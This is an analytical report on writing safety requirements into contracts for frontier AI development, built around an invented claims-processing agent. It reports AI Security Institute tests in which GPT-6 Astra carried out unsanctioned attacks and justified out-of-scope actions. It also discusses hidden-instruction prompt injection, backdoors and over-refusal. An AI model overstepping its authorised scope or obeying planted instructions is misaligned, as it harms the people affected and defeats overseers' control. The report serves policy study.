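# Contracts for buying frontier AI development when safety is hard to specify

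## What is being bought, and why safety is hard to write into the contract

Governments and companies pay AI developers to build, adapt or prototype frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. The buyer is the body that pays and that will use or release the result. The vendor is the company that does the work, usually a frontier developer or a firm building on a developer's model. The buyer wants a safe result, and the vendor usually does too. But nobody yet knows how to write "safe" into a contract as a deliverable, something the vendor must hand over before payment is due, in terms that would let a court or a test settle whether it has been delivered. Economists and lawyers met the same difficulty long before AI, in contracts for coal and for research, and much of what they learned applies here.

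### Four kinds of purchase

"Buying AI" covers several different transactions. The simplest is access, where the buyer pays to use an existing model on the vendor's standard terms. The buyer can seldom rewrite those terms, but it can compare them with its own needs, which the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public procurement teams, calls gap analysis. *Guide to AI procurement* (2025), by the Australian law firm Allens, warns that some vendors put their terms behind hyperlinks and can change them at will.

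In an adaptation, the vendor alters an existing model for one buyer, for example by training it further on the buyer's records or connecting it to the buyer's databases. A commissioned prototype tests whether something can be done at all. For example, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) gave four frontier developers awards of up to $200 million each to prototype military workflows. A vendor may also train a model from scratch for the buyer, on data and for purposes that the buyer chooses.

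Contracts for adaptations, prototypes and models trained to order are development contracts, the subject of this report. Unlike contracts for access alone, they let the buyer set its own requirements, but the buyer has to know what to ask for. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency made the same distinction in the model clauses it released in March 2025. Allens describes the clauses for services that may use AI as fairly high-level, and those for developing AI tools as much more detailed, with terms on testing, monitoring, data and security. In practice the distinction is less clear. An adapted model inherits much of its behaviour from training that the vendor did earlier, for other customers and without the buyer's input, so a promise about the adapted model largely covers work the buyer did not commission.

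### The parts of a development contract

Contracts for every kind of development have roughly the same parts. They open with the requirement, a statement of work that sets out what the vendor must do or deliver. Allens advises buyers to describe the problem and the outcome they want when asking for bids, then write detailed specifications once they have chosen a solution. Otherwise, a vendor can argue that the scope has grown and charge for the extra work.

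The price rule sets what the buyer pays for. In a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum for an agreed result, whatever the work costs the vendor. In a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the vendor's allowable costs and adds a fee. In an outcome-based contract, the buyer pays according to a result measured in use or in a test. Acceptance is the agreed check that determines whether a deliverable meets the requirement and payment is due. Buyers of ordinary software usually run this check around delivery. Allens thinks this is unlikely to be adequate for bespoke AI, because the model, its data and its surroundings keep changing and the system may need retraining.

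Information rights determine whether the buyer may see test reports, the training method and logs, and which auditor, if any, gets access. The terms on changes determine who may alter the system or the requirement after signature, and who pays if, for example, the vendor has to retrain the system because of a new data source. Remedies are what the buyer gets if the vendor falls short, such as repair, a refund, damages or the right to end the contract.

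These parts depend on one another, and most of them depend on the requirement. If the requirement is vague, the buyer has nothing definite to check in an acceptance test or to tie payment to. Allens notes that ending a contract for breach may also be difficult if the agreement contains no clear, measurable requirements. The firm also reports that vendors commonly insist on supplying AI "as is", and often resist even a promise that the system will match its documentation. If a buyer accepts such terms, adding a loosely worded sentence about safety gives it very little protection.

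Public buyers have little good contract language to copy. Kim and Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, on cybersecurity 3.0%, and on fairness and accountability 2.4%. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one strong clause can matter more than twenty weak ones, and few state purchases resemble frontier development. But the figures give some idea of how public buyers usually draft contracts.

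### An invented purchase

In this invented example, a public agency pays a vendor $40 million for a customised frontier model that will work in its claims system as an agent, meaning that it takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. It will read claims, ask claimants for missing documents, update records and pass cases on for payment, completing 200,000 tasks a month. The agency's lawyers have written one safety requirement into the statement of work: the model "must not act outside the scope it is authorised for".

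This is a big contract by the standards of state government. Kim and Kesari report a median of about $1 million across more than 600 state contracts documented by 2023 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. So the agency can afford good lawyers and some testers of its own. The clause reads well, and both sides would probably sign it without much argument, but they would argue about it later.

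### How safety differs from ordinary performance

Suppose the agency also wants the model to send at least 95% of claims to the right department. This requirement is easy to write down. Staff mark the right department for each claim in a sample, then count how many the model sent there. In symbols, if *f*(*x*) is what the model does with input *x*, then *f*(*x*) must be correct for at least 95% of inputs drawn from the agency's normal flow of claims.

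The scope clause has a different logical form. It requires that for every input *x* the model could ever meet, the action *f*(*x*) belong to *A*(*x*), the set of actions the agency has authorised in that situation. Nobody can list all the inputs, and somebody would have to work out *A*(*x*) for each of them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the general argument that a complete contract with an AI system would have to specify the right action and the right reward for every pair of input and output, which is infeasible because there are too many possible outcomes to work through. The agency could soften "must not" to "must hardly ever", which turns the clause back into a rate. But it would then have to specify the inputs over which to measure that rate, and the set of possible inputs is still open-ended.

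Whether an act is within scope also depends on how the model is used. A model may be right to reopen a closed claim for a supervisor but not for the claimant. The agency grants the permissions, connects the databases and writes the daily instructions, so the same model could comply with the clause in one office and breach it in another. The vendor has a fair case for refusing to guarantee compliance, because it does not control how the agency sets up and instructs the model.

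A model's record on ordinary work is a poor guide to its performance under attack. Honest claims do not target the model's weaknesses, but a dishonest claimant can hide an instruction in an uploaded letter and try again until one works. A model might handle a million honest claims perfectly and fail on the first such letter. Some weaknesses may be there before delivery. Allens says a contract should cover threats including poisoned training data and backdoors, which lie dormant until someone enters the phrase that triggers them.

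Failures may be rare and may be discovered late. If the agency's model steps out of scope once in 100,000 tasks, it does so about twice a month, and any one of those acts could expose a family's medical records. An acceptance test of a few thousand tasks would most likely show none of them. Other failures will come to light only when the agency introduces a new form, or when an auditor reads the logs long after the final payment.

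A further difficulty is that the vendor may not know how to make a model stay in scope, even with a reason to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, which is very nearly what the agency's clause requires, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on an interview in the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, and that Jain said it was still difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. In this case, then, the quality that a buyer can measure most easily improved while the one in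 the safety clause got worse.

The UK's AI Security Institute had seen something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Eastern Eye reports, the model completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it went ahead after the testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Sometimes it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, then justified the action, for instance on the grounds that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of the behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how it would behave in a claims office. The tests do show that a plain instruction to stay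 in scope was not enough for this model. A contract clause that repeats the instruction to the vendor still leaves the vendor to find a way to make the model comply.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives a reason to expect this. A developer trains a model with a reward function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour. These functions often leave out part of what people value, unintentionally and unavoidably. The paper likens this to an employer's inability to write down everything it wants from an employee. The agency cannot fully specify what it wants from the vendor, and the vendor has the same problem with the model.

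### Gaps, and who decides what goes in them

An incomplete contract does not settle what must happen in every situation that may arise. Hart (2017) says in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, that lawyers had long known that real contracts are incomplete, while economic theory had studied contracts that covered everything. He and Sanford Grossman asked who has the right to decide about whatever a contract leaves out.

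*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) uses the example of a power plant that stands next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and the parties cannot provide for each of them in advance. In Hart's later version, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters ten years on. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may have the right to deliver it. The plant's owner can offer to renegotiate, but bringing coal from elsewhere is expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up. A power company that expects it may decide not to build next to the mine, even where that would have been the efficient location.

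Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it. If the plant's owner buys the mine, he can order low-ash coal and the hold-up disappears, but the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better ways of running it.

"Safe", like "pure", is hard to define fully in a contract. Suppose that a year after delivery the agency discovers that its model obeys instructions hidden in claimants' attachments, and the contract doesn't mention attachments. The vendor owns the weights and the means of training, so it decides whether to retrain the model and at what price. The agency has meanwhile rebuilt its claims process around the model, and Allens expects replacing an AI system to take longer than replacing ordinary IT. The agency therefore depends on the vendor,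 much as a buyer that has built next to a mine depends on that mine.

The simplest economic model in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to the prize that Hart shared with Bengt Holmström, shows how this affects the vendor's work beforehand. Suppose some extra safety work would cost the vendor $2 million and be worth $3 million to the agency. If the two could describe the work and prove that the vendor had done it, they would agree on a price between those figures and both would gain. If they cannot, they bargain once the work exists. The vendor, as owner, can then count on *v*, the value of the work in its best other use, plus half of the remaining gain, which comes to (3 + *v*)/2 in millions of dollars. Work that only fits this agency's rules might have a *v* of 0.4, so the vendor expects $1.7 million, less than its cost, and does not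 do it. Work that also makes the AI model safer for other customers might have a *v* of 2, so the vendor expects $2.5 million and goes ahead. The difference is wider in practice because the vendor can sell one improvement to many customers at once, which the economic model leaves out. On this reasoning, a frontier vendor will take better care of general safety than of one agency's idea of scope.

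The agency's position is worse than the coal buyer's in one respect. Grossman and Hart assume that once events have unfolded, the relevant details become clear and the parties can write a new contract about them at no cost. The mine can dig low-ash coal if the buyer pays enough. After a failure, the agency and the vendor will know one more behaviour to forbid, but the vendor may still not know how to train it away, and renegotiation may buy only another attempt.

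*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* raises a standing objection to the literature on incomplete contracts, which is that most papers appeal to transaction costs and take the gaps as given, without deriving them from anything deeper. This leaves open the possibility that more time spent drafting would close the gaps. It probably would for some terms of an AI contract, such as a notice period. It is much less likely to do so for the scope clause, where the missing text would have to contain knowledge that neither party has.

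A contract that cannot specify what to do can still specify who decides. According to the Academy, the central lesson of Hart's work is that carefully allocated decision rights can partly substitute for rewards that nobody can specify in a contract. An agency is unlikely to buy a frontier developer the way a power plant buys a mine, but it can bargain for particular rights, such as the right to suspend the agent or refuse an update.

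### Seeing a failure and proving it

A fact is observable if the two parties can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a court or an arbitrator. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit the distinction to Grossman and Hart. In Grossman and Hart's model, each manager sees what the other has invested but can't prove it to an outsider. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, also trace gaps in contracts to this problem of proof, since the parties may be unable to describe events in enough detail for a court to establish afterwards which events occurred.

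Suppose the agency's log shows the model opening the file of a claimant's brother to confirm an address. The agency's staff and the vendor's engineers both read the log, and may privately think the model went too far. To rule for the agency, an arbitrator would have to find that the brother's file lay outside "the scope it is authorised for", but the contract doesn't list any files. The vendor's lawyer will say that confirming addresses is part of the task. The agency can complain or decline to renew, but withholding any of the $40 million would be risky.

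When the agency cannot observe part of the vendor's work, the vendor has an incentive to do less of it, a problem known as moral hazard. The Academy defines this as a situation in which an agent whose actions are hidden may raise its own payoff at the expense of the relationship as a whole. In the claims contract, the hidden action might be the weeks that engineers spend trying to make the model misbehave. The usual remedy is to tie pay to a result that both sides can measure. But the weaker a result is as evidence of effort, the less pay should depend on it, because otherwise the buyer is mostly paying for luck. Rare failures are very weak evidence of effort. Suppose a careful vendor's model breaches scope twice a month on average and a careless vendor's model does so four times. If breaches occur independently, the careful vendor's model will still have three or more in about 32% of months,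 and the careless vendor's model will have two or fewer in about 24%. The observed counts will follow these percentages only if somebody notices every breach.

Measuring something else may make matters worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for general readers, *Contract Theory* (2016), summarises a 1991 result by Holmström and Paul Milgrom: if a job has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the rest. The paper's example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If the agency paid according to claims closed per day, it could likewise draw effort away from safety.

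Vendors also want to win the next contract, and Holmström showed in 1982 that concern for future business can make people work hard under a flat payment. OpenAI applied its own standard in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern for reputation is probably the main thing that protects many buyers at present, but it rewards vendors only for what the market can eventually find out.

The agency may never find out whether the model it bought is safe. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know the quality of petrol, can judge clothes by looking at them before purchase, and learn the quality of wine by drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer often cannot judge the quality even after use, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain in a review that traces the idea to Darby and Karni in 1973. After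 a year without a known breach, the agency cannot tell whether its model stayed in scope, avoided a breach by luck, or went out of scope without anybody noticing.

The standard theory, though, assumes that the seller knows what the customer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006) describes an expert who can diagnose the customer's need and then either meets it or cheats. A mechanic, for example, knows whether the gearbox was sound. The vendor of a frontier model knows more than the agency, but it has no comparable diagnosis. Even an honest vendor could report only which tests it had run and what still worried it. Penalties for dishonesty are useful, but they cannot make the vendor reveal what it does not know.

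Parts of the contract can still be specified. Grossman and Hart themselves call it a very strong assumption that nothing about a deal can go into the contract. A buyer of coal who cannot define purity, for example, can still specify the number of tons. The Open Contracting Partnership cautions that even the most stringent contract is no failsafe, and that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A demand that the model never leave its scope may well be unrealistic. But the agency can make payment depend on whether the vendor ran an agreed test, kept a complete log, or cut off a tool within an hour of the agency's request, because an arbitrator can establish each of these.

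## Writing the safety requirement

The claims agency's lawyers wrote that the model "must not act outside the scope it is authorised for". They could rewrite that sentence as a process for the vendor to follow, a number for the model to reach, an outcome that must never occur, or a goal that the vendor must argue it has met. An arbitrator would check something different in each version, and the vendor could comply with any of them without making the model much safer.

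### Four versions of one clause

A process clause might read: "Before delivery, the vendor shall assign four engineers for six weeks to try to make the model act outside its scope, using the methods in Annex A, and shall give the agency a full log of their attempts and corrections." An arbitrator can check nearly all of this from timesheets, logs and dates. The vendor can also honestly promise to do this work, because it depends only on the vendor's own staff. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that service levels in AI contracts are often process commitments, such as data quality and timely investigations, without guarantees of outcomes.

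A vendor can still do the work badly. It could assign its least experienced engineers, pick attacks it knows the model resists, and correct each failure by training the model on the exact wording that caused it. The log would be complete, but the model might still obey the next dishonest letter because the wording was new. The agency could set a minimum level of experience or choose some of the attacks itself. But the more closely it prescribes the method, the more likely the method is to be out of date by the time the vendor uses it.

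A threshold clause might read: "On tasks drawn from the agency's normal flow of claims, the model shall act outside its scope in no more than 1 task in 10,000." Wiggin prefers thresholds to one-off pass-or-fail tests because a model may give different results for identical inputs. An arbitrator can count breaches if the parties have agreed which actions the model may take in each test task and who marks the results.

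An average can hide a serious weakness, though. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 monthly tasks contain a hidden instruction from a dishonest claimant, and the model obeys 1% of these instructions but makes no other mistakes. That gives 20 breaches a month, exactly 1 in 10,000, so the vendor complies. But a claimant who sends 100 such letters has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). A glance at the wrong address also counts the same as the release of a medical file. And the vendor can reduce the number of breaches by training the model to pass every awkward claim to a human, which keeps the model in scope but makes it much less useful. The agency would need at least two more numbers, one for hostile inputs and one for the share of claims the model must complete without help.

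The lawyers might prohibit an outcome by writing, "The model shall not open, alter or disclose any record that is not linked to the claim it is working on." The buyer could then prove a breach with one log entry, such as the opening of the file of the claimant's brother, without arguing about what "scope" means. But the lawyers have to think of each forbidden outcome in advance, and the vendor isn't liable for any they leave out. The model could obey this clause and still pay a claim twice, or get a summary of the brother's file from another software tool without opening the file. A vendor's lawyer could argue that nobody had explicitly forbidden the act, and an arbitrator might well agree. GPT-6 Astra produced a similar argument in the UK tests.

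At the earlier rate of one breach in 100,000 tasks, the agency's model would break an absolute ban about 24 times a year. The parties would probably add a word such as "material" or "repeated" to make the clause tolerable, and then argue about that word. A better solution for some outcomes is to block them outside the model. If the database returns only the records linked to the current claim, whatever query the model sends, the vendor is promising that ordinary access controls work, which testers know how to check. The agency can't do this for every outcome, since no database setting will stop the model from writing a misleading letter to a claimant.

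The fourth version sets a goal: "The vendor shall show, by a written argument supported by evidence, that the risk of the model acting outside its scope in the claims system is acceptably low. The agency may reject the argument, giving reasons." Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. The wording requires the vendor to address hidden instructions, new forms and anything else that affects the risk, whether or not the lawyers thought of it. It also leaves the method to the vendor, which knows far more about the model than the agency does.

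An arbitrator could establish that the vendor delivered the argument, that the tests it relies on took place, and that the agency gave reasons for its decision. But an arbitrator could not apply "acceptably low" unless the parties attach a figure to it or name somebody to decide. A vendor could comply by writing well, choosing favourable evidence and leaving out the tests that went badly, so the agency needs a reader who can notice what is missing.

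Research funders leave methods open for a similar reason, since bidders may have ideas the funder has not thought of. Openness may not help as much with safety. A funder backing twenty projects can be satisfied if only three succeed. The claims agency is buying one model and bears the consequences of its worst behaviour, so an excellent method in one part of the work does not make up for neglect in another. An open requirement suits the agency only if it can recognise a poor answer and has the right to refuse it.

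### "Minimal refusal rates"

A few undefined words can set the level of safety in a contract, even if they appear far from any safety clause. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an expanded version, numbered P00003, of OpenAI's 2025 agreement to build prototypes for the Pentagon. The outlet obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Its list of deliverables includes testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, typically on safety grounds.

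Both parties deny that the phrase was in the contract they signed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, which had agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. But the Justice Department attorney who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the attorney said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow.

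The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. It also obtained a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A later version, signed on 27 February, keeps the heading about mission models, but the government has blacked out the text beneath it. It is fairly safe to say from this evidence that somebody in the Pentagon wanted the phrase. Whether OpenAI ever accepted it is unproven, and the company has issued a specific denial.

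The drafters didn't say whether "minimal" refusals meant the fewest the vendor can technically achieve or the fewest its safety rules allow. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 10,000 requests, and reviewers find that 60 refusals were right and 240 were mistakes, such as refusing to summarize a report on explosives for an analyst. Under the first meaning, the target is zero, and each of the 60 correct refusals is a defect. Under the second, the target is 60, or 0.6%. The drafters also didn't say which requests count towards the rate or what the "national security problem sets" in the same passage contain. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. The wording fits equally well with a milder reading, that the Pentagon was tired of mistaken refusals.

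The phrase is also part of a definition, which gives it more force than an aspiration would have. A model that refused more often would arguably not be a "mission model", so a vendor that kept stronger safeguards could fail to deliver the product. A buyer that only wanted fewer mistakes could instead set two thresholds, such as accepting at least 99% of the legitimate requests in one annex and refusing at least 99% of the dangerous requests in another. The parties would then have to agree on which requests belong in the second annex, a safety decision that "minimal" lets them avoid.

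Other Pentagon wording from the same period leaves similar gaps. An order quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* gave the department's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary procurement criterion. It also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A critic quoted there called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, makes the more basic objection that the criterion is undefined.

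### Two principles as contract terms

The US government has since gone further with two other qualities that are hard to define. An executive order of July 2025 requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. Under the memorandum, a truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A neutral model does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks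 for them or can readily see them. The drafters faced the same problem as the claims agency's lawyers, although neither principle is about staying in scope.

Vought relies largely on documentation. In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, resources for users, and a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles. If the planned use calls for more, the agency can ask about training, the instructions built into the system, content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, and to label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. He sets no minimum score for either principle.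 National security systems are exempt, though he encourages agencies to apply the memorandum to them where feasible.

The Pentagon followed with templates on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three: a form on which the office that needs the model selects the documents to demand, wording that tells bidders what to submit, and contract language for the statement of work. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that a contractor must respond within 15 business days to written notice that an output may violate the principles. The templates also apply to subcontractors, and officials can tailor the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase.

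An arbitrator could easily tell whether a vendor had met the deadline of 15 business days, but the claims agency's model would complete about 140,000 tasks in those three weeks. The delay matters little if the complaint is about one slanted paragraph, but if the model has begun to obey instructions hidden in attachments, the agency needs the right to stop it on the first day.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May to carry out Vought's memorandum, contains a complete clause. The clause combines several of the forms that the claims agency could use. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, which is a process requirement. It must also ensure that the system's default responses do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint.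 Read literally, that prohibits an outcome, so a single bad answer would be a breach. The department also tells its contracting officers to include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but the clause contains no figures, so each office has to supply its own.

Vought's requirement is that models "shall be truthful". The Department of Energy's clause softens this, requiring contractors to supply a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". This is probably as much as a vendor could honestly sign, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never state a falsehood. But it commits the vendor only to orienting the system toward accuracy, and such a system can still be wrong quite often.

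The clause is least certain about testing. The contractor must run evaluations that include "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. In such a test, the examiner sends the model two requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request to praise a senator from one party and a request to praise a senator from the other, and compares the answers. The examiner can count refusals and find, for example, that the model refuses 4% of the requests about one party and 2% of those about the other. But people may well dispute whether the two senators were comparable, and the clause does not specify how large a gap amounts to bias. It is also unclear who writes the tests, because the contractor must use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

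Such tests cannot check some of what the principles require. Acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" depends on somebody having decided which information is reliable, which the parties often dispute on contested questions. A developer's intention is also hard to test, because a model trained on data chosen for accuracy might give similar answers to one trained on data chosen for politics. The buyer would need the developer's internal records to tell them apart.

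The Department of Energy partly gets around these gaps by specifying who decides. If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can send written notice and set a period for correction. If the contractor still falls short, the government can withhold payment for the affected deliverables, suspend particular functions or pursue termination. An arbitrator would then mainly decide whether the government's judgment was reasonable, which is easier than deciding whether the model was neutral. This is the kind of allocation of decision rights recommended in Hart's work. It also gives officials considerable discretion over vendors, which may be more worrying in disputes about politics than about scope.

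Critics focus on these weak points. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, objects that Vought's memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. EPIC (2026) and three other civil-society groups called the principles ill-defined and urged the General Services Administration to drop them from a draft of its AI contract terms. The agency completed the terms in September, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly, which might deter smaller contractors from bidding.

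The claims agency could borrow the documents, notices, time limits and payment conditions, but it would need to adapt them. The Department of Energy wrote its terms mostly for systems that answer questions, and it describes their outputs as advisory only. An agent that updates records and passes cases on for payment does more than advise. The plainer terms further down are more useful for this purchase, because they require controls over access and roles and the ability to log and audit what the system does. The department has also excluded, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, citing the complexity of applying the policy to research and development. The claims agency may face the same difficulty, since it is paying for development.

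### Borrowing the vendor's own safety policy

Many frontier developers publish a policy on how they test their models and which safeguards they apply. A buyer can avoid much drafting by writing that the vendor "shall comply with its safety policy". Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document binding as if the parties had copied it into the contract. The vendor's staff already know the policy, and the buyer can now enforce what was a voluntary promise.

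The buyer should first check what the policy covers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, covers catastrophic risks. Under it, the developer always analyses four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A vendor could comply fully with such a policy while its model read the wrong claimants' files every day. Incorporating the policy into the contract would add to the agency's scope clause but could not replace it.

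Another risk is that the vendor rewrites the policy. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its commitments as the Responsible Scaling Policy, and issued version 3.0 in February 2026. If a contract signed that January required compliance with "the vendor's Responsible Scaling Policy", the two sides could later disagree about which version applied. If the wording meant whichever version was current, the vendor could change its contractual duties by publishing a new one, without asking the buyer. The Department of Energy requires its contractors to give advance written notice of material changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the outputs it uses. Notice gives a buyer time to object, but an objection has little force unless the contract attaches a consequence to it.

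The simplest protection is to attach a dated copy of the policy to the contract, so that an arbitrator has a fixed text to read. But the copy will go out of date, perhaps within months, and a vendor with many customers will not want to maintain an old testing regime for one of them. The copy also keeps whatever discretion the original gave the developer. In METR's example, the developer goes ahead only when it deems the risk acceptable, and attaching that sentence to a contract does not limit what risk the developer may accept.

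Under a "no weaker than" clause, the vendor may revise its policy as long as the new version protects the buyer at least as well as the one in force at signature. The clause works only if the parties can rank two policies. METR's revision of its example between August and November 2025 shows why that may be hard. In the summary of the August version, outside assessment "may inform decisions", and the safety measures include filtering the training data, releasing the model in stages and keeping its written reasoning open to inspection. In the November summary, the developer gives independent evaluators access to its most capable model versions, except those that are about as safe as others or safer, but it promises only "sufficient" safety measures. The later summary makes a firmer commitment to outside evaluation but is less specific about safeguards, so an arbitrator would struggle to say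 which version was stronger overall.

The parties can make the comparison easier by choosing a few commitments and requiring that none of them weaken. For example, METR's November version has the developer run lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, a measure of how much computation has gone into a model. Suppose a vendor began testing at each fourfold increase instead, but examined twice as many risks. It would breach an item-by-item clause, but under a general "no weaker than" clause it could argue that the policy had improved. The item-by-item clause is stricter, and a breach of it is easier to prove. It may sometimes block a sensible trade-off, so the buyer should keep the right to agree to one.

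A state-of-the-art duty avoids tying the contract to any one document. Wiggin describes contracts that refer to external standards or "good industry practice" and oblige the supplier to keep improving the system. It notes that suppliers may resist paying for all the upgrades this requires. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, and the code defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An arbitrator would need expert witnesses to apply such a standard. Experts in a mature trade can describe what competent firms do, but only a few developers have relevant experience at the frontier of AI, and most of the witnesses will have worked for one of them.

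If those developers all relaxed their policies in the same year, a duty tied to industry practice would relax too. The EU definition partly guards against this by looking beyond common practice, but that makes compliance harder to establish. METR drew its example primarily from the safety chapter of the same code, but said in November that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art. Even a vendor whose practices were state-of-the-art might be unable to keep an agent reliably in scope, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

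For the claims agency, a frozen list is the best starting point. The lawyers could attach five or six commitments that matter for this purchase, such as testing before each update and keeping full logs, and forbid the vendor to weaken any of them without written consent. They could add a state-of-the-art duty for risks nobody foresaw at signing, and name an expert to settle disputes about it. The vendor could revise the rest of its policy freely if it told the agency before each change took effect.

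## Fixed-price, fixed-scope contracts

Suppose the claims agency signs its $40 million contract at a fixed price. Neither side can then change the statement of work without the other's agreement. If the work costs the vendor $34 million, it keeps $6 million. If the work costs $47 million, the vendor loses $7 million and the agency still pays $40 million. If the statement of work covers only text and images, and claimants begin sending video after three months, the agency has to ask the vendor to quote for the extra work. The vendor faces little competition for that work because the agency can't easily hire anyone else by then.

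Public buyers like fixed-price, fixed-scope contracts because they know the price in advance and don't have to audit the vendor's costs. The vendor also has a strong incentive to work efficiently.

### Work that suits a fixed price

Training the model to send 95% of claims to the right department suits a fixed price. The agency has past claims with the right answers, and the test won't change during the work. A vendor that has adapted models for other customers can estimate the cost fairly closely. The parties should name the version of the underlying model, since a new version after delivery could change its accuracy.

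Keeping the agent in scope is different because nobody knows in advance what it will take. Suppose the vendor sees a 60% chance that known methods will be enough, costing $20 million, and a 40% chance that it will need new research, costing $60 million. Its expected cost is $36 million, so a price of $40 million looks profitable, but the vendor has a 40% chance of losing $20 million. A cautious vendor will ask for more money, or for wording loose enough that the known methods satisfy it. If several firms bid, the lowest bid may come from the firm that has most underestimated the research.

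A fixed price also protects the buyer only as long as the vendor stays. NASA ordered new spacesuits from two companies on fixed-price terms, and one of them, Collins, left even though NASA had relaxed those terms. The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG* reports that NASA had earlier made partial payments to both companies, although the contracts required them to complete each milestone first.

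### The incentive to cut what the contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as their main example. In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to reduce cost, but some of the cost reductions harm quality in ways the contract cannot cover. A contractor on a fixed price can introduce a cheaper method without the government's approval and keep the whole saving. To profit from a better method, it has to negotiate a higher price, and it gets only part of the gain.

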